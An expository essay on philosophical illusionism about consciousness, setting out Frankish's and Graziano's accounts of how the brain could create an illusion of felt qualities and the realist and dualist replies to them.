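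The philosopher Pete Mandik denies that felt qualities exist but also doubts that there is an illusion of them. He argues that an illusion reliably fools people in certain conditions, and that few people outside philosophy departments look inward and find something inexplicable. Frankish replies that people do reliably reach that conclusion once someone has introduced them to the idea and they have thought about it a little. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about game-show doors that fools people only if they know something about probability. But if people have to be introduced to the idea first, illusionists need to show that the mistake comes from introspection and not from what people were told.

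Prinz worries that explaining the illusion may be as hard as explaining felt qualities. Frankish answers that it is usually easier to create the illusion of a miracle than to perform one. That is true of stage magic, where the audience is already conscious. Illusionists about consciousness have to explain how a brain without felt qualities becomes so convinced that it has them, and it is less clear how easy that will be.

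Dennett's argument is more persuasive as advice about research than as advice about what to believe now. A doctor may test for the most common illness first without being sure the patient has it. Frankish also presents illusionism as a policy of distrusting the intuition that felt qualities are real and seeing how far illusionists can get without it. He allows that we might fall back on a radical theory if all attempts to explain consciousness within ordinary science failed, but he does not say when we should conclude that they have failed.

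### How many philosophers agree

Illusionism has few supporters. The PhilPapers Survey of 2020 asked academic philosophers about a wide range of questions, and about 1,800 of the 7,700 it approached completed it. Roughly 1,000 answered a question about theories of consciousness, and could choose more than one answer. These are the shares who accepted or leaned towards each view:

| View of consciousness | Share |
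|---|---|
| Functionalism: mental states are defined by what they do | 33.0% |
| Dualism: the mind is not wholly physical | 22.0% |
| Identity theory: mental states are brain states | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism: consciousness exists throughout nature | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism: there is no such thing as consciousness | 4.5% |

Eliminativism was the option closest to illusionism, but Frankish avoids that word because it suggests that belief in felt qualities is only a theoretical mistake. He also describes conscious states as functional states, so some illusionists may have chosen functionalism. The true share of illusionists could therefore be higher than 4.5%. In the same survey, 62% said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 30% said there is not. Many of the 30% may believe in felt qualities that science can explain, so that figure does not measure support for illusionism either.

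### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements of illusionism put more weight on what its defenders accept. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary Frankish checked in September 2025, describes conscious experiences as real but not what they seem. Frankish compares consciousness to a rainbow, which is real as an optical effect of sunlight on water droplets but an illusion as a coloured arch standing at some place in the sky.

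In the summary, Frankish also describes what he denies more narrowly, concentrating on "irreducibly subjective" properties, which only the person having the experience can observe and which nobody could describe in scientific terms. A conservative realist may agree that there are no such properties and still believe that pain has a felt quality. To call her an illusionist, Frankish has to show that a felt quality must be irreducibly subjective. He still thinks it must, and argues that any weaker idea of a felt quality turns out to be either strong illusionism or full realism. Kammerer's argument about hidden commitments would support this claim, if it is right.

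According to the same summary, many animals have conscious experiences even though they can introspect little, if at all. In 2016 Frankish explained the functional sense of "what it is like" in terms of introspection, so in that sense such an animal's experiences would not be like anything for it. He now ties consciousness more closely to the pattern of reactions to a stimulus, such as changes in attention, mood and motivation. On this view, introspection is needed for the illusion of felt qualities but not for consciousness. This makes it easier for him to say that a fish in pain is conscious, but moves his idea of consciousness further from what realists mean by the word.

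In *Closing the Cartesian bureau de change*, Frankish (2026) places this approach in a "post-Cartesian" paradigm, in which scientists treat consciousness as a complex functional state and study it by ordinary methods. He comments on a book by the philosopher Walter Veit, who traces consciousness to an ancient system that helped early animals choose between actions by making things feel good or bad. In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) defends his account against Frankish and three other critics.

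## How the brain could produce an illusion of experience

Illusionists hold that nothing has felt qualities, so they have to explain why people are so sure that their own experiences do. This is called the illusion problem. A solution would describe how the brain comes to make this judgement, a kind of question psychologists and neuroscientists know how to study. There are several proposals, but very little direct evidence for any of them.

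Realists face much the same question, because they must still explain how a brain that has felt qualities comes to talk about them. Chalmers calls this the meta-problem of explaining why people judge that consciousness poses a hard problem.

### What a solution has to predict

Suppose a woman looks at a red apple. She judges that the apple is red and, if she thinks about her own experience, that the red also feels a certain way to her. She is inclined to think that this felt redness is:

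- simple, because she cannot find any parts in it;
- private, because nobody else can compare it with their own;
- indescribable, because no words would convey it to someone blind from birth;
- immediately known, because she does not have to work out that it is there.

A solution should predict these judgements, along with the common conviction that no physical process could be the felt redness.

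A theory of the illusion should also explain why people's judgements that they have experiences are so persistent. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, discusses a stage trick in which a woman appears against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. Spectators do not see a head, and unsophisticated ones conclude that she has none until they learn how the trick works. François Kammerer argues that the illusion of experience must be more like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the visual system actively misrepresents the lengths of two lines, because both illusions persist whatever people come to believe about them. In *Can you believe it?*, he adds that a good theory must explain why illusionism strikes so many people as absurd.

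### Graziano's attention schema

In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano (2016) imagines building, one piece at a time, a robot that looks at an apple and describes its awareness as we would.

| What the robot's brain contains | What the robot can report | What it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified model of the apple, and a language system that can search it | The apple is red, round and in a certain place | Whether it is aware of the apple |
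| The same, plus a model of itself | Its height, its character and where it grew up | What mental relationship it has with the apple |
| The same, plus a model of its own attention | It has a mental hold on the apple | What that hold is physically made of |

Graziano uses "attention" to mean the brain's deeper processing of some signals at the expense of others. Signals from the apple compete with those from the plate, the table and the wall, and for the moment the brain processes the apple's more deeply. The brain can control this process better by keeping track of it, so it builds a model of attention, which he calls the attention schema. He named it after the body schema, the model the brain uses to keep track of the limbs.

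The attention schema leaves out neurons and electrical signals because the brain has no practical use for that information. It depicts attention as something inside a person that takes hold of things and lets her act on them. If someone asks a robot with such a schema about the physical properties of its hold on an apple, it finds none in its model and reports an essence without physical properties. Graziano thinks we talk about our own awareness for the same reason.

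This would explain most of the judgements about the apple. Awareness seems private because the schema represents attention as hidden from other people, and it seems simple and hard to describe because the schema leaves out how attention works. It seems immediately known because the schema runs automatically. As Graziano puts it in *Illusionism Big and Small*, the woman cannot choose to switch it off, just as she cannot choose to see a banana when she is looking at an apple.

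The conviction that awareness is non-physical is harder to explain this way. Graziano's robot says its awareness is non-physical because he wrote that line for it. Chalmers has pointed out that we often fail to perceive that something is physical without perceiving it as non-physical. The body schema also leaves out muscles, blood vessels and bones, yet people do not conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano could reply that we can see our arms but not our attention. In that case, the conviction comes partly from reasoning about what we cannot see, and not from the schema alone.

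### Testing the attention schema

Graziano, Webb and Kean tested a prediction of the theory. A visual cue drew people's attention to one side, and a target then appeared on the same side or the opposite one. People respond faster to targets where they are already attending, so the difference in response times measures how much attention the cue drew. In some trials, a mask stopped people from noticing the cue, while in others the researchers adjusted the mask so that people reported seeing the cue.

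The cue drew attention even when people were unaware of it, but their attention fluctuated significantly more over the period tested than when they were aware of it. Graziano had predicted this because a controller usually works less well without an accurate model of what it controls. For example, someone with an anaesthetised arm can still move it, but less steadily.

He also cites work by Aaron Schurger and colleagues, who found that activity in the visual cortex was more stable when people were aware of a stimulus. Other evidence concerns the temporoparietal junction, which is active when people judge what someone else is aware of. Damage there can make people unaware of things on one side of space.

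These findings support a link between reported awareness and the control of attention, but they do not test whether felt qualities are an illusion. A realist could say that a felt experience of the cue steadies attention, or that whatever steadies attention also produces the experience. To test whether felt qualities are an illusion, researchers would need evidence that the schema depicts attention as a felt, non-physical grasp of things, and that this depiction causes people to believe in felt qualities.

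Graziano's *Illusionism Big and Small* makes this limit clearer. It shows how to add the same kind of illusion to two rival theories, by supposing that the brain has a simplified model of how well it integrates information, or of how it broadcasts information widely. Graziano suspects that all three theories describe one underlying process. But if an illusionist can replace attention with something else and keep the rest of the explanation, evidence about attention gives that explanation little support.

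### Why Graziano prefers "caricature"

Graziano prefers to call consciousness a caricature of attention, and in 2016 he gave three reasons for avoiding the word "illusion." Most people take it to mean that nothing is there, but attention is real. They also take it to mean that the brain has made a mistake, but a simplified model is useful because it leaves things out. And they assume that an illusion needs someone to experience it, which makes the theory sound circular. He objected only to the word, and by 2024 he was describing his theory as openly illusionist.

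He also had a practical reason. Blackmore quotes him as writing in 2019 that calling the theory illusionism "is the kiss of death for a theory." She sympathises, but thinks he and his colleagues would have avoided confusion by using the label from the start.

Frankish accepts most of Graziano's points and distinguishes two senses of "illusion". The first is the brain's simplified picture of its own processes, which may be inaccurate and still work very well. The second is the judgement that we are acquainted with an inner world of felt qualities, which he considers false, though believing it may do us some good. He calls phenomenal consciousness "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature."

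### Humphrey's feedback loops

According to Frankish, Nicholas Humphrey, the psychologist who compared sensations to the Penrose triangle, traces the illusion to our reactions to things. On this theory, light from the apple prompts a response in the woman's brain that evaluates what is happening to her. The response is a kind of expression that stays inside the brain, where it interacts with the signals still arriving from her eyes and sets up complex feedback loops. When her brain monitors these loops, they appear to have strange qualities and a strange relation to time, and she seems to find a magical inner world.

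In the triangle comparison, the loops correspond to Gregory's real, open structure, and felt redness corresponds to the impossible solid object it appears to be. The comparison also suggests that the illusion would last because the woman cannot inspect her own loops from another angle, whereas a visitor can walk around Gregory's structure and see the gap.

But the comparison leaves out the most important step. Geometry explains why the structure looks like a triangle from one position, but nobody has worked out why a feedback loop should seem like redness to the brain that monitors it, or why it should seem like a quality at all.

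Frankish suggests that research on split-brain patients could help to test theories such as Humphrey's and Graziano's. Both halves of such a patient's brain show signs of consciousness in the everyday sense, so if felt qualities are an illusion of introspection, each half must be able to introspect and be fooled. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga reviewed the experiments in 2016 and tentatively concluded that each half can. This conclusion fits illusionism, but a realist would also expect both halves to have experiences and report on them. It also does not show that either half contains the loops Humphrey describes.

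Humphrey rejects the label "illusionist" partly because he thinks it is "bad politics" and invites people to ignore or mock the theory. His more serious reason is that sensations represent something real. The woman's sensation represents both the light reaching her eyes and how she feels about it. He describes felt qualities as a paintbox the brain uses to depict how she feels.

Frankish thinks the brain may use this paintbox to depict a vast pattern of neural activity as a simple feeling. He compares this to a skilled magician's effect, not to a traveller hallucinating an oasis. He adds that introspection might sometimes indicate a response that never happened. People could then be wrong about how they feel, which Humphrey seems to deny.

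### Pereboom's qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis

The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a simpler proposal, the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis. According to Kammerer, Pereboom claims only that the hypothesis is an open possibility, not that it is true.

When the woman sees the apple, her visual state has some property that introspection reliably detects. Introspection represents this property as having a certain qualitative nature, the one she has in mind when she thinks about felt redness, but the property does not have that nature. The mechanism is built into her, so it will keep representing her experience this way even if she accepts the hypothesis.

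Pereboom's version is milder than strong illusionism. He says experiences do have phenomenal properties, but introspection is wrong about their qualitative nature. Kammerer restates the idea in Frankish's terms, on which the real property is only quasi-phenomenal and nothing has the felt quality. Frankish's argument that weak illusionism is unstable would apply to Pereboom's version.

Physicalists can use the hypothesis to answer a common argument. No amount of knowledge about the woman's brain seems to reveal why red looks the way it does to her, and some philosophers conclude that its look is not physical. If Pereboom is right, the look does not exist as she conceives it, so facts about her brain could not explain it, only why she represents her experience that way.

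Pereboom does not explain how introspection adds a qualitative nature, or why it adds one sort for red and another for green. He also has no experiment to support the idea. The brain could plausibly misrepresent its own states, since the psychology of perception shows that it misrepresents other things. For example, Graziano points out that an apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, while the brain represents it as simply having a colour.

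Pereboom and Frankish also disagree about the property that introspection detects. Frankish thinks it consists in what the visual state does, such as drawing attention or prompting a memory. Pereboom argues that it could also include something intrinsic, which the state has apart from its effects. If it does, the common intuition that our experiences affect us through their intrinsic nature would be right. Frankish thinks illusionists can treat that intuition as another misrepresentation and do not need intrinsic properties.

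### Shabasson's unconscious inference

In the proposals so far, the brain forms a misleading picture of its own states. Shabasson thinks the illusion comes instead from an unconscious inference, and that the brain has no inner picture of felt redness. He relies on three hypotheses.

**Introspective opacity.** When the woman sees the apple, her brain enters a physical state typical of seeing red things. Another process in her brain identifies the type of state. She can report the result, but she cannot observe the state's physical features or the process that identified it.

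**The infallibility intuition.** Someone who sees an apple as red accepts that it may turn out to be orange, but not that she was wrong about its seeming red to her. Shabasson suggests this is because she can check the apple by looking again, but cannot check how her brain classified its own state. He thinks the brain could misclassify a state, although it rarely does.

**The justification constraint.** It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is." Someone who makes a judgement also assumes, at least tacitly, that something justifies it.

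Together, these lead her to reason unconsciously as follows:

1. I know infallibly that I am having a red experience.
2. If so, there is something that justifies this judgement.
3. So that something, felt redness, exists.

Her judgement is actually based on a physical feature of her brain state, but she can't access that feature through introspection, so felt redness serves as a stand-in for it.

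She must also think felt redness differs from felt greenness, since otherwise her evidence would fit "green" just as well as "red" and her judgement would be arbitrary. If she thinks they differ, she must think each has its own nature. Shabasson adds that people can tell two completely simple things apart only if they think they grasp each as a whole. The perceiver therefore believes she knows exactly what redness is like. Because she is unaware that she inferred any of this, the knowledge seems immediate.

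### Why felt redness would seem indescribable

People can describe how a unicorn differs from a leprechaun, although neither exists, because they have an idea of what each is like. On Shabasson's view, the woman has no such idea of felt redness. She believes that it exists and that it differs from felt greenness, but she can't describe it because her brain does not represent what it is like.

He explains the other judgements in the same way. Redness seems simple because she does not represent it as having parts. It seems private because two people have nothing to compare. It seems to resist physical explanation because no physical process could look like a match for something she does not represent. He notes that non-physical explanations would do no better. If a dualist told her that redness was some non-physical property, she could still imagine having that property without the redness.

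This answers Chalmers's objection better than Graziano does, because it predicts that people will resist every explanation of felt qualities, without requiring the brain to depict those qualities as non-physical. But simplicity raises a similar difficulty. The brain can fail to represent something as having parts without representing it as having none, just as a person who has never thought about the inside of a stone does not conclude that it has no inside.

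Another difficulty is that people are certain of many things without seeming to be directly acquainted with them. In *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, an exchange with the philosopher Schwarz, Kammerer gives the examples of logic, mathematics and delusions. He was criticising Schwarz's account of certainty, but the examples also matter for Shabasson, who relies on certainty to explain why we believe in felt qualities. Shabasson could reply that we can check a proof but not a sensation, and that certainty is only one of the three ingredients in his account. Delusions are harder for him to answer, because a deluded person may also be unable to check the belief.

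People also sometimes seem to correct judgements about their own sensations. Kammerer mentions someone mistaking a sudden cold sensation for pain. Schwarz thinks such a person may know the sensation perfectly well and only mislabel it, as someone might wrongly call gnocchi a kind of pasta. This reply is less useful to Shabasson, because the judgement that people supposedly treat as infallible is about what type of state they are in. He concentrates on colour, where such corrections are rarer.

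Shabasson reports no experiments and calls parts of his theory speculative. Kammerer grouped an early draft with the stage trick because it explained the illusion by something missing and a faulty inference. Shabasson now says the inference is automatic and no belief can stop it. Researchers might be able to test that claim, for example by looking for people whose sense of felt quality weakens as they come to accept the theory.

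### The demand to be understood

Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson suggested in 2019 that the puzzle of consciousness arises from how the brain makes its best guesses about the world. When a woman sees what looks like a red apple, her brain is very confident that she is seeing red but less sure why, since the apple might be wax or she might be dreaming. Because the red stays fixed while its explanation varies, she comes to think of redness as something in its own right.

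Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, think that this leaves out other people. In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, they argue that humans have an unusually strong drive to make others understand their inner states. When the woman tells a friend that the apple is red, he understands the word, but she feels that she has not conveyed everything. We usually accept an explanation if it helps us grasp a pattern, but we want an explanation of experience to give someone else the experience itself, which no explanation can do.

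They support this with estimates of how much information each channel carries. The optic nerve carries about 10 million bits per second, while conscious report carries a few hundred at most. An adult reading silently at about 240 words a minute takes in roughly 190 bits per second. On these figures, vision carries about 50,000 times as much as reading, far more than the "two orders of magnitude" the paper gives. The gap matters less than it seems, though, because much of what the optic nerve carries may never become part of anyone's experience.

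The proposal explains why experience seems indescribable, but it explains less well why experience seems simple. If words fail because the woman's experience contains too much information, the experience should seem complicated. A crowded market is also too detailed to describe in full, but nobody concludes that it is non-physical. Fernando and colleagues could reply that people want listeners to relive an experience and don't want this when they describe a market. The difference would then come from what people want from a description, not from the narrowness of language.

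As evidence for the drive, they cite Oliver Sacks's account of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language. He could draw and play noughts and crosses, but could not grasp the idea of a question, and he seemed to yearn for language. They add that apes trained to use symbols do not invent new ones for their feelings. These observations suggest that people need language to wonder about felt qualities, but they do not show whether a child without language seems to himself to have them.

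Fernando and colleagues also describe simulations in which they rewarded artificial agents for influencing one another and for being influenced. The agents came to spend more time with one another than with inanimate objects. The simulations test whether such a reward can produce social behaviour, but not whether the drive to be understood makes anyone believe in a hard problem.

The three researchers are not illusionists. They think there is more to experiencing pink than judging something to be pink, and they accept that explaining why people find the hard problem puzzling does not solve it. Their account also depends on there being something that words leave out. A realist can say this is a felt quality, and an illusionist can say it is detailed information about the apple and how to respond to it.

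The philosopher David Rosenthal has reportedly argued that intuitions about indescribable qualities may be weaker outside Western, educated societies. If so, that would support explanations that rely on culture and count against Shabasson, who assumes that most or all people share these intuitions.

### A program that reports indescribable colours

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris wanted to see whether software could reproduce some of the puzzling judgements. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes the resulting Python program, which takes typed commands. Some commands tell the program that it has "experienced" a colour, which it stores as a number from 0 to 255. The red of the apple might be stored as 20, and a very similar red as 21.

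The program answers questions with the help of a theorem prover, a tool that works out what follows from a set of statements. The theorem prover can use the differences between the stored colours, but not the numbers themselves. This leads to three kinds of judgement:

- **Indescribable colours.** The program can judge that the apple's red is closer to orange than to blue. Asked whether the colour is number 20, it answers that it does not know, though it treats each colour as having a definite value.
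- **Inverted colours.** It concludes that another agent's colours could be systematically swapped with its own without any difference in how the two describe similarities.
- **No mistakes about experience.** It judges that an agent can be wrong about the world but not about what it has experienced. This comes from rules about appearance and evidence that Kammerer had proposed as part of the human mind.

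The program shows that a reasoner can conclude that it has indescribable inner states simply because it lacks access to some of its own information. Chalmers had suggested something similar about people. But the program's rules were written to produce these judgements, so it cannot show that human brains work this way. Muehlhauser did not think the program came close to deserving moral concern.

The program is also an awkward model for strong illusionists, because its colours have hidden values that someone could swap. On Shabasson's view, there is no felt redness behind the woman's judgement, so there is nothing to swap. The program is closer to a weak illusionist's picture of the mind.

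Muehlhauser hoped that a longer series of such programs might eventually include every feature of human consciousness that researchers could name. He and Shlegeris stopped because the work took more effort and taught them less than they expected. The theorem prover needed a lot of code that had nothing to do with consciousness, and could not easily express vague beliefs or reasoning about conversations between agents. Muehlhauser had guessed that about one mechanism in five would turn out, once coded, to be better or worse than it first seemed. He lowered that estimate after trying a few.

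### What nobody has explained yet

Most of these proposals explain general features of experience, such as why it seems private or hard to describe, but do much less to explain particular qualities. Graziano's attention schema is the same whether a person attends to an apple, a tune or a toothache. This helps explain why we say we are conscious of all three, but the schema alone cannot explain why they seem so different. Marinsek and Gazzaniga suggest that different systems in the brain may each produce a separate illusion, in which case illusionists would need an explanation for each.

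Illusionists can explain some of the relations between qualities. On Shabasson's theory, red seems more like orange than like green because the corresponding brain states are more alike. He thinks the woman tells redness from greenness by things like the objects she associates with each and what she is ready to do when she sees them. But when she looks at the apple, red seems to her to have a vivid character of its own, beyond its position among other colours and its associations. An illusionist has to explain at least why it seems that way.

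Illusionists have two main ways to explain how the brain could produce an illusion of experience, and each has a serious gap. If the brain represents felt qualities, as Pereboom supposes, illusionists need to explain what makes a brain state represent one quality and not another. The usual explanation of why a perception represents an apple is that apples cause it, but a quality that nothing has cannot cause anything. Frankish has called this a tough question. Shabasson avoids it by denying that the brain represents what redness is like, so that a person contemplating her own felt redness is "contemplating nothing whatsoever." He then has to explain why felt redness seems so vivid, and not more like a word on the tip of the tongue.

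Rey, who has defended a view like illusionism for decades, thinks that some aspects of colour experience strongly resist this kind of explanation. Frankish agrees that illusionists cannot yet explain specific features of experience, or even see what the explanations would look like. He still thinks their approach is the most promising, because he expects research on the brain to change people's views about what can be explained.

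## Views that keep experience but disagree about its nature

Most philosophers who think the mind is physical do not deny felt qualities. According to David Papineau's *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’* (2019), the standard materialist view is that experience exists but people have false ideas about it, such as that it cannot be physical. On this view, a woman with a headache can say that the pain really hurts, that the hurting made her take an aspirin, and that nothing went on in her head beyond what neuroscientists study. Illusionists have to deny that the pain really hurts, and anyone who thinks feelings are non-physical has trouble explaining how the hurting made her take the aspirin.

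### Felt qualities as brain states

Jesse Prinz has developed one of the more detailed physicalist theories. According to a review of his book *The Conscious Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Prinz holds that a person consciously perceives something only when her brain combines the thing's properties into a single representation from her point of view and makes that representation available to working memory, the short-term store we use to hold a phone number in mind.

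Nobody could deduce from this description how red looks. Prinz thinks such a deduction is unnecessary, because scientists can infer from correlations and partial explanations that the experience is identical to what is described. Frankish replies that an explanation is too partial if it leaves out the felt quality.

The correlations alone cannot decide between these views. A dualist would also expect a certain brain state whenever someone sees red, and an illusionist would expect it whenever someone is disposed to say that red has a felt quality. Prinz can reply to the dualist that an identity is simpler than two things that always occur together, but this does not help against the illusionist, who also believes only in the brain state.

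Prinz also thinks we can know our own experiences without further representing them, because the brain states are themselves representations and are available to thought. Through them we learn about the world and about how our minds present it. For example, we see fairly sharp boundaries between colours because our minds impose colour categories. Frankish doubts that we learn anything about the brain states themselves this way, just as someone who reads a biased newspaper gets a distorted picture of events but does not learn what the ink is made of.

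### Thoughts that contain an experience

Katalin Balog tries to explain why felt qualities would seem non-physical even if they were physical. Her account is a version of the phenomenal concept strategy, which the philosopher Brian Loar introduced in 1990. A phenomenal concept is an idea of an experience that someone forms by attending to it, such as the idea of how this headache feels. Supporters of the strategy think that the apparent gap between brain and feeling comes from the peculiar way these concepts work rather than from a real gap.

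Balog points out that we can think about pain without having any, as when someone tells a dentist "I am not in pain." But Balog holds that when a woman attends to her own excitement and thinks about how it feels, the excitement is part of the thought and helps make it a thought about excitement. Most thoughts don't work this way. For example, if thoughts are physical, a thought about an atom is made of atoms, but that is not why it is about atoms.

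The way we think about experience could explain why facts about the brain never seem to account for how it feels. We think of water partly in terms of what it does, so a chemist can explain water by explaining why H₂O is transparent and safe to drink. But an excited person thinks of her excitement by having it, rather than in terms of what it does. A description of her neurons therefore does not connect with her idea of the excitement, even if the excitement is nothing but activity in those neurons.

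Balog uses this account to resist the argument from zombies. These four claims cannot all be true:

1. We can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person that has no felt qualities.
2. If we can conceive of such a duplicate, it is possible.
3. People have felt qualities.
4. Physicalism is true, so the physical facts settle all the facts.

As Balog presents the dispute, each side gives up a different claim:

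| View | Claim it rejects |
|---|---|
| Dualism | 4: physicalism is true |
| Illusionism | 3: people have felt qualities |
| Balog's physicalist realism | 2: what we can conceive of in this way is possible |

In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) finds it strange that illusionists doubt their own experience before they doubt claim 2. If phenomenal concepts work as she says, we could conceive of zombies whether or not they were possible, because our idea of excitement would be unconnected to our idea of the brain in either case.

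Chalmers has a general objection to this strategy. If we can conceive of a zombie that lacks these special concepts, the physical facts do not explain why we have them. If we cannot, zombies have them too, and the concepts do not explain what is special about our situation.

Balog replies that the answer depends on how we describe the concepts. We can conceive of a zombie that lacks "a thought containing a feeling," but not of one that lacks the corresponding brain state. She thinks these are two descriptions of one fact, and that the first explains our puzzlement while the second is physical. Chalmers objects that the gap between the two descriptions raises the original problem again, but Balog answers that this objection assumes claim 2. She concludes that each side can defend itself from its own starting assumption, but neither can refute the other without begging the question.

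In *Disillusioned*, Balog imagines yogis who can think directly about certain brain states by being in them, although those states have no felt quality. The yogis' thoughts contain what they are about, just as the woman's thought contains her excitement, but the yogis find nothing mysterious in them. Containment alone therefore does not explain our puzzlement about consciousness, and Balog concludes that an explanation has to mention felt experience. This makes her account useful to a physicalist who already believes in felt qualities, but it gives an illusionist little reason to believe in them.

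Frankish adds that Balog thinks an experience has its felt character before anyone forms a thought about it. If so, we can ask how the brain produces that character and why nobody else can detect it. Facts about our concepts will not answer these questions. Balog could reply that anyone who asks them is already using a phenomenal concept, which is why the questions seem so hard.

### Experience as more than physics describes

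Dualists and panpsychists agree with Balog that felt qualities exist, but think that no physical account of the brain could include them. Chalmers argues that such accounts explain what things do, while our idea of pain is not an idea of something with a certain function. Strawson and Philip Goff make the related point that physics describes matter only by its structure and behaviour. For example, physicists describe mass as what makes things attract one another and resist acceleration, but they do not say what, if anything, has these powers.

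The main difficulty for these views is causation. Many philosophers accept that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a principle they call causal closure. If felt qualities are not physical, they seem to play no part in causing physical events. A dualist must say either that pain never makes anyone wince or that some physical events lack a sufficient physical cause.

Goff (2016), in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, thinks the second option is less outlandish than it sounds. Paul Churchland has argued that non-physical causes would break the law of conservation of energy. Goff answers with a point from Papineau, himself a physicalist: physicists have discovered several basic forces, and a mental force would be consistent with the law if it returned whatever energy it took. Goff adds that philosophers often assert causal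 closure but rarely defend it. However, the possibility of a mental force is not evidence that one exists.

If felt qualities play no part in producing our beliefs about experience, we would hold the same beliefs without those qualities, so it looks like a lucky coincidence that the beliefs are true. A dualist can say that laws of nature link each brain process to the right feeling, but Chalmers, who has sympathy for dualism, concedes that the laws might then have linked our pain behaviour to pleasure. He thinks the most promising answer gives experience a role in the processes that lead us to talk about it.

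Goff prefers a view called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Suppose that hunger always accompanies stimulation of a certain part of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Neuroscientists describe this stimulation by its causes, its effects and its chemistry. According to a Russellian monist, hunger is what the stimulation is in itself, apart from what it does. On this view, hunger makes people eat because it is the same state that neuroscientists say makes them eat. Every physical event still has a physical cause.

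Many Russellian monists, including Strawson and Goff, are panpsychists, since it seems natural to suppose that all matter has an inner nature of the same general kind. Frankish objects that this is an extravagant way to give human feelings a causal role. Goff replies that someone could apply Russellian monism only to the creatures we already think are conscious. Panpsychists also have to explain how the experiences of many tiny things could add up to one person's experience.

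Frankish concedes that Russellian monism is consistent with science, but calls it a "fifth wheel" because it makes no predictions about how anything behaves. Goff thinks that introspection gives us reason to believe in felt qualities, just as the senses give us reason to believe in tables, and that neither has to be infallible to do so. If he is right, a theory can be worth believing because it makes room for something we know about, even if it predicts nothing new. But illusionists can then ask how reliable introspection is, and Frankish says he is happy to argue about that.

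### Whether physicalists can keep felt qualities

Illusionists and dualists both criticize physicalist realists, whose position lies between theirs. Frankish challenges weak illusionists to say what remains of a felt quality that is not private, intrinsic or indescribable, and his challenge applies to all physicalist realists. He wants an answer that contains nothing a physicalist has to reject but describes something an illusionist denies. Schwitzgebel's definition by example meets the first condition but not the second, because illusionists accept it too.

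James Tartaglia argues in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* that the concept of felt redness conflicts with the idea that felt redness is a physical property. People learn what philosophers mean by felt redness by contrasting it with the redness of a flower, which everyone can see, while felt redness is there only for the person looking. He compares identifying felt redness with a physical property to trying to show that "square" and "circle" are two ideas of one shape.

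Physicalists can argue that felt redness may be private only in the sense that one person has special access to it. A woman can feel her own pulse and also read it on a monitor. Only she can feel it from within, but it is the same pulse. This example cannot settle whether the physicalists are right, though, because how the pulse feels to her is itself one of the qualities in dispute.

Balog would also reject Frankish's demand for a description. On her account, a person understands felt qualities by having them, and no description in other terms could replace that. Tartaglia objects that the phenomenal concept strategy makes phenomenal concepts empty, as if we were aware only of "something or other" when we look at a flower. This is a good objection to versions in which the concepts merely point to felt qualities, but not to Balog's, in which a thought about redness contains the redness itself.

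If Balog is right, physicalists can answer Frankish only by telling people to attend to their experience. Frankish would say that people who do this are attending to whatever creates the illusion. The exchange shows that the residue is hard to describe, but it may still exist.

Chalmers attacks the middle position in a different way. He says that the hard problem arises because there is something it is like to be us, whether or not experience is private or non-physical. Someone who says that experience is physical, describable and defined by its relations to other things still has to explain why certain brain processes feel like anything. Only strong illusionists can make the problem disappear, because they deny that there is anything it is like to be us. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, so he does not expect illusionism to dissolve the problem.

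Papineau replies that "hard problem" can mean two things, and that physicalists have an answer to each:

- It may be the feeling that experience must be something extra. Chalmers asks how physical processes "give rise to" experience, and Papineau thinks this wording already assumes that they are distinct. Fire gives rise to smoke, but H₂O does not give rise to water. Physicalists can say that the feeling is mistaken and look for its psychological causes.
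- It may be that nobody can deduce facts about experience from physical facts. Physicalists can accept this and deny that it matters, because two independent ideas can be ideas of the same thing.

These replies show that physicalist realism is consistent. They are unlikely to satisfy someone who wants to know why one brain process is pain and another is the taste of coffee. Papineau thinks identities do not need this kind of explanation, while Frankish expects any true identity to become intelligible eventually. Whether the charge of instability holds depends on which of them is right, not on anything specific to illusionism.

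Some versions of the dispute may be about words. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, thinks that every plausible physicalist theory has to admit some illusion, and that certain theories admit so much that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal. Chalmers makes a similar point. Two physicalists may agree about which brain processes occur and which properties people wrongly attribute to them, and differ only over what to call "phenomenal consciousness."

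### An illusionist who rejects physicalism

Tartaglia accepts that felt qualities are an illusion but does not conclude that physicalism is true. He argues that we built our physical picture of the world from experience, so if experience misleads us, we should be less confident in that picture. Historians would likewise have to rethink ancient Egypt if they found a central book completely unreliable. He does not think we should doubt science, but he holds that the objective world it describes depends on a further reality, as the world of a dream depends on the waking world. He denies that this further reality is mental and thinks we can say nothing substantive about it.

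Frankish answers that, for illusionists, experience misleads us only about its felt quality and not about the things we perceive, just as a road map that shows motorways in blue is still a good guide to where they go. He also doubts that a reality about which we can say nothing helps to explain consciousness. His first answer seems enough to protect science. Tartaglia's position still matters because it shows that someone could accept illusionism without physicalism, or physicalism without illusionism.

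### Mandik's quietism

Pete Mandik denies that felt qualities exist, but he also doubts that there is an illusion of them, and he thinks both sides should drop the subject. In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), he argues that the word "phenomenal" means too little for anyone to be under the illusion that something is phenomenal.

Philosophers explain "phenomenal" with words such as "qualitative," "feely" and "what-it's-like," and then explain those words in terms of one another. Everyday language does not provide a non-circular explanation either. In ordinary English we feel heat and textures, but we do not "feel" the difference between blue and green. Mandik adds that singers who claim to know what love is like do not seem to be saying that their mental states have a special kind of property.

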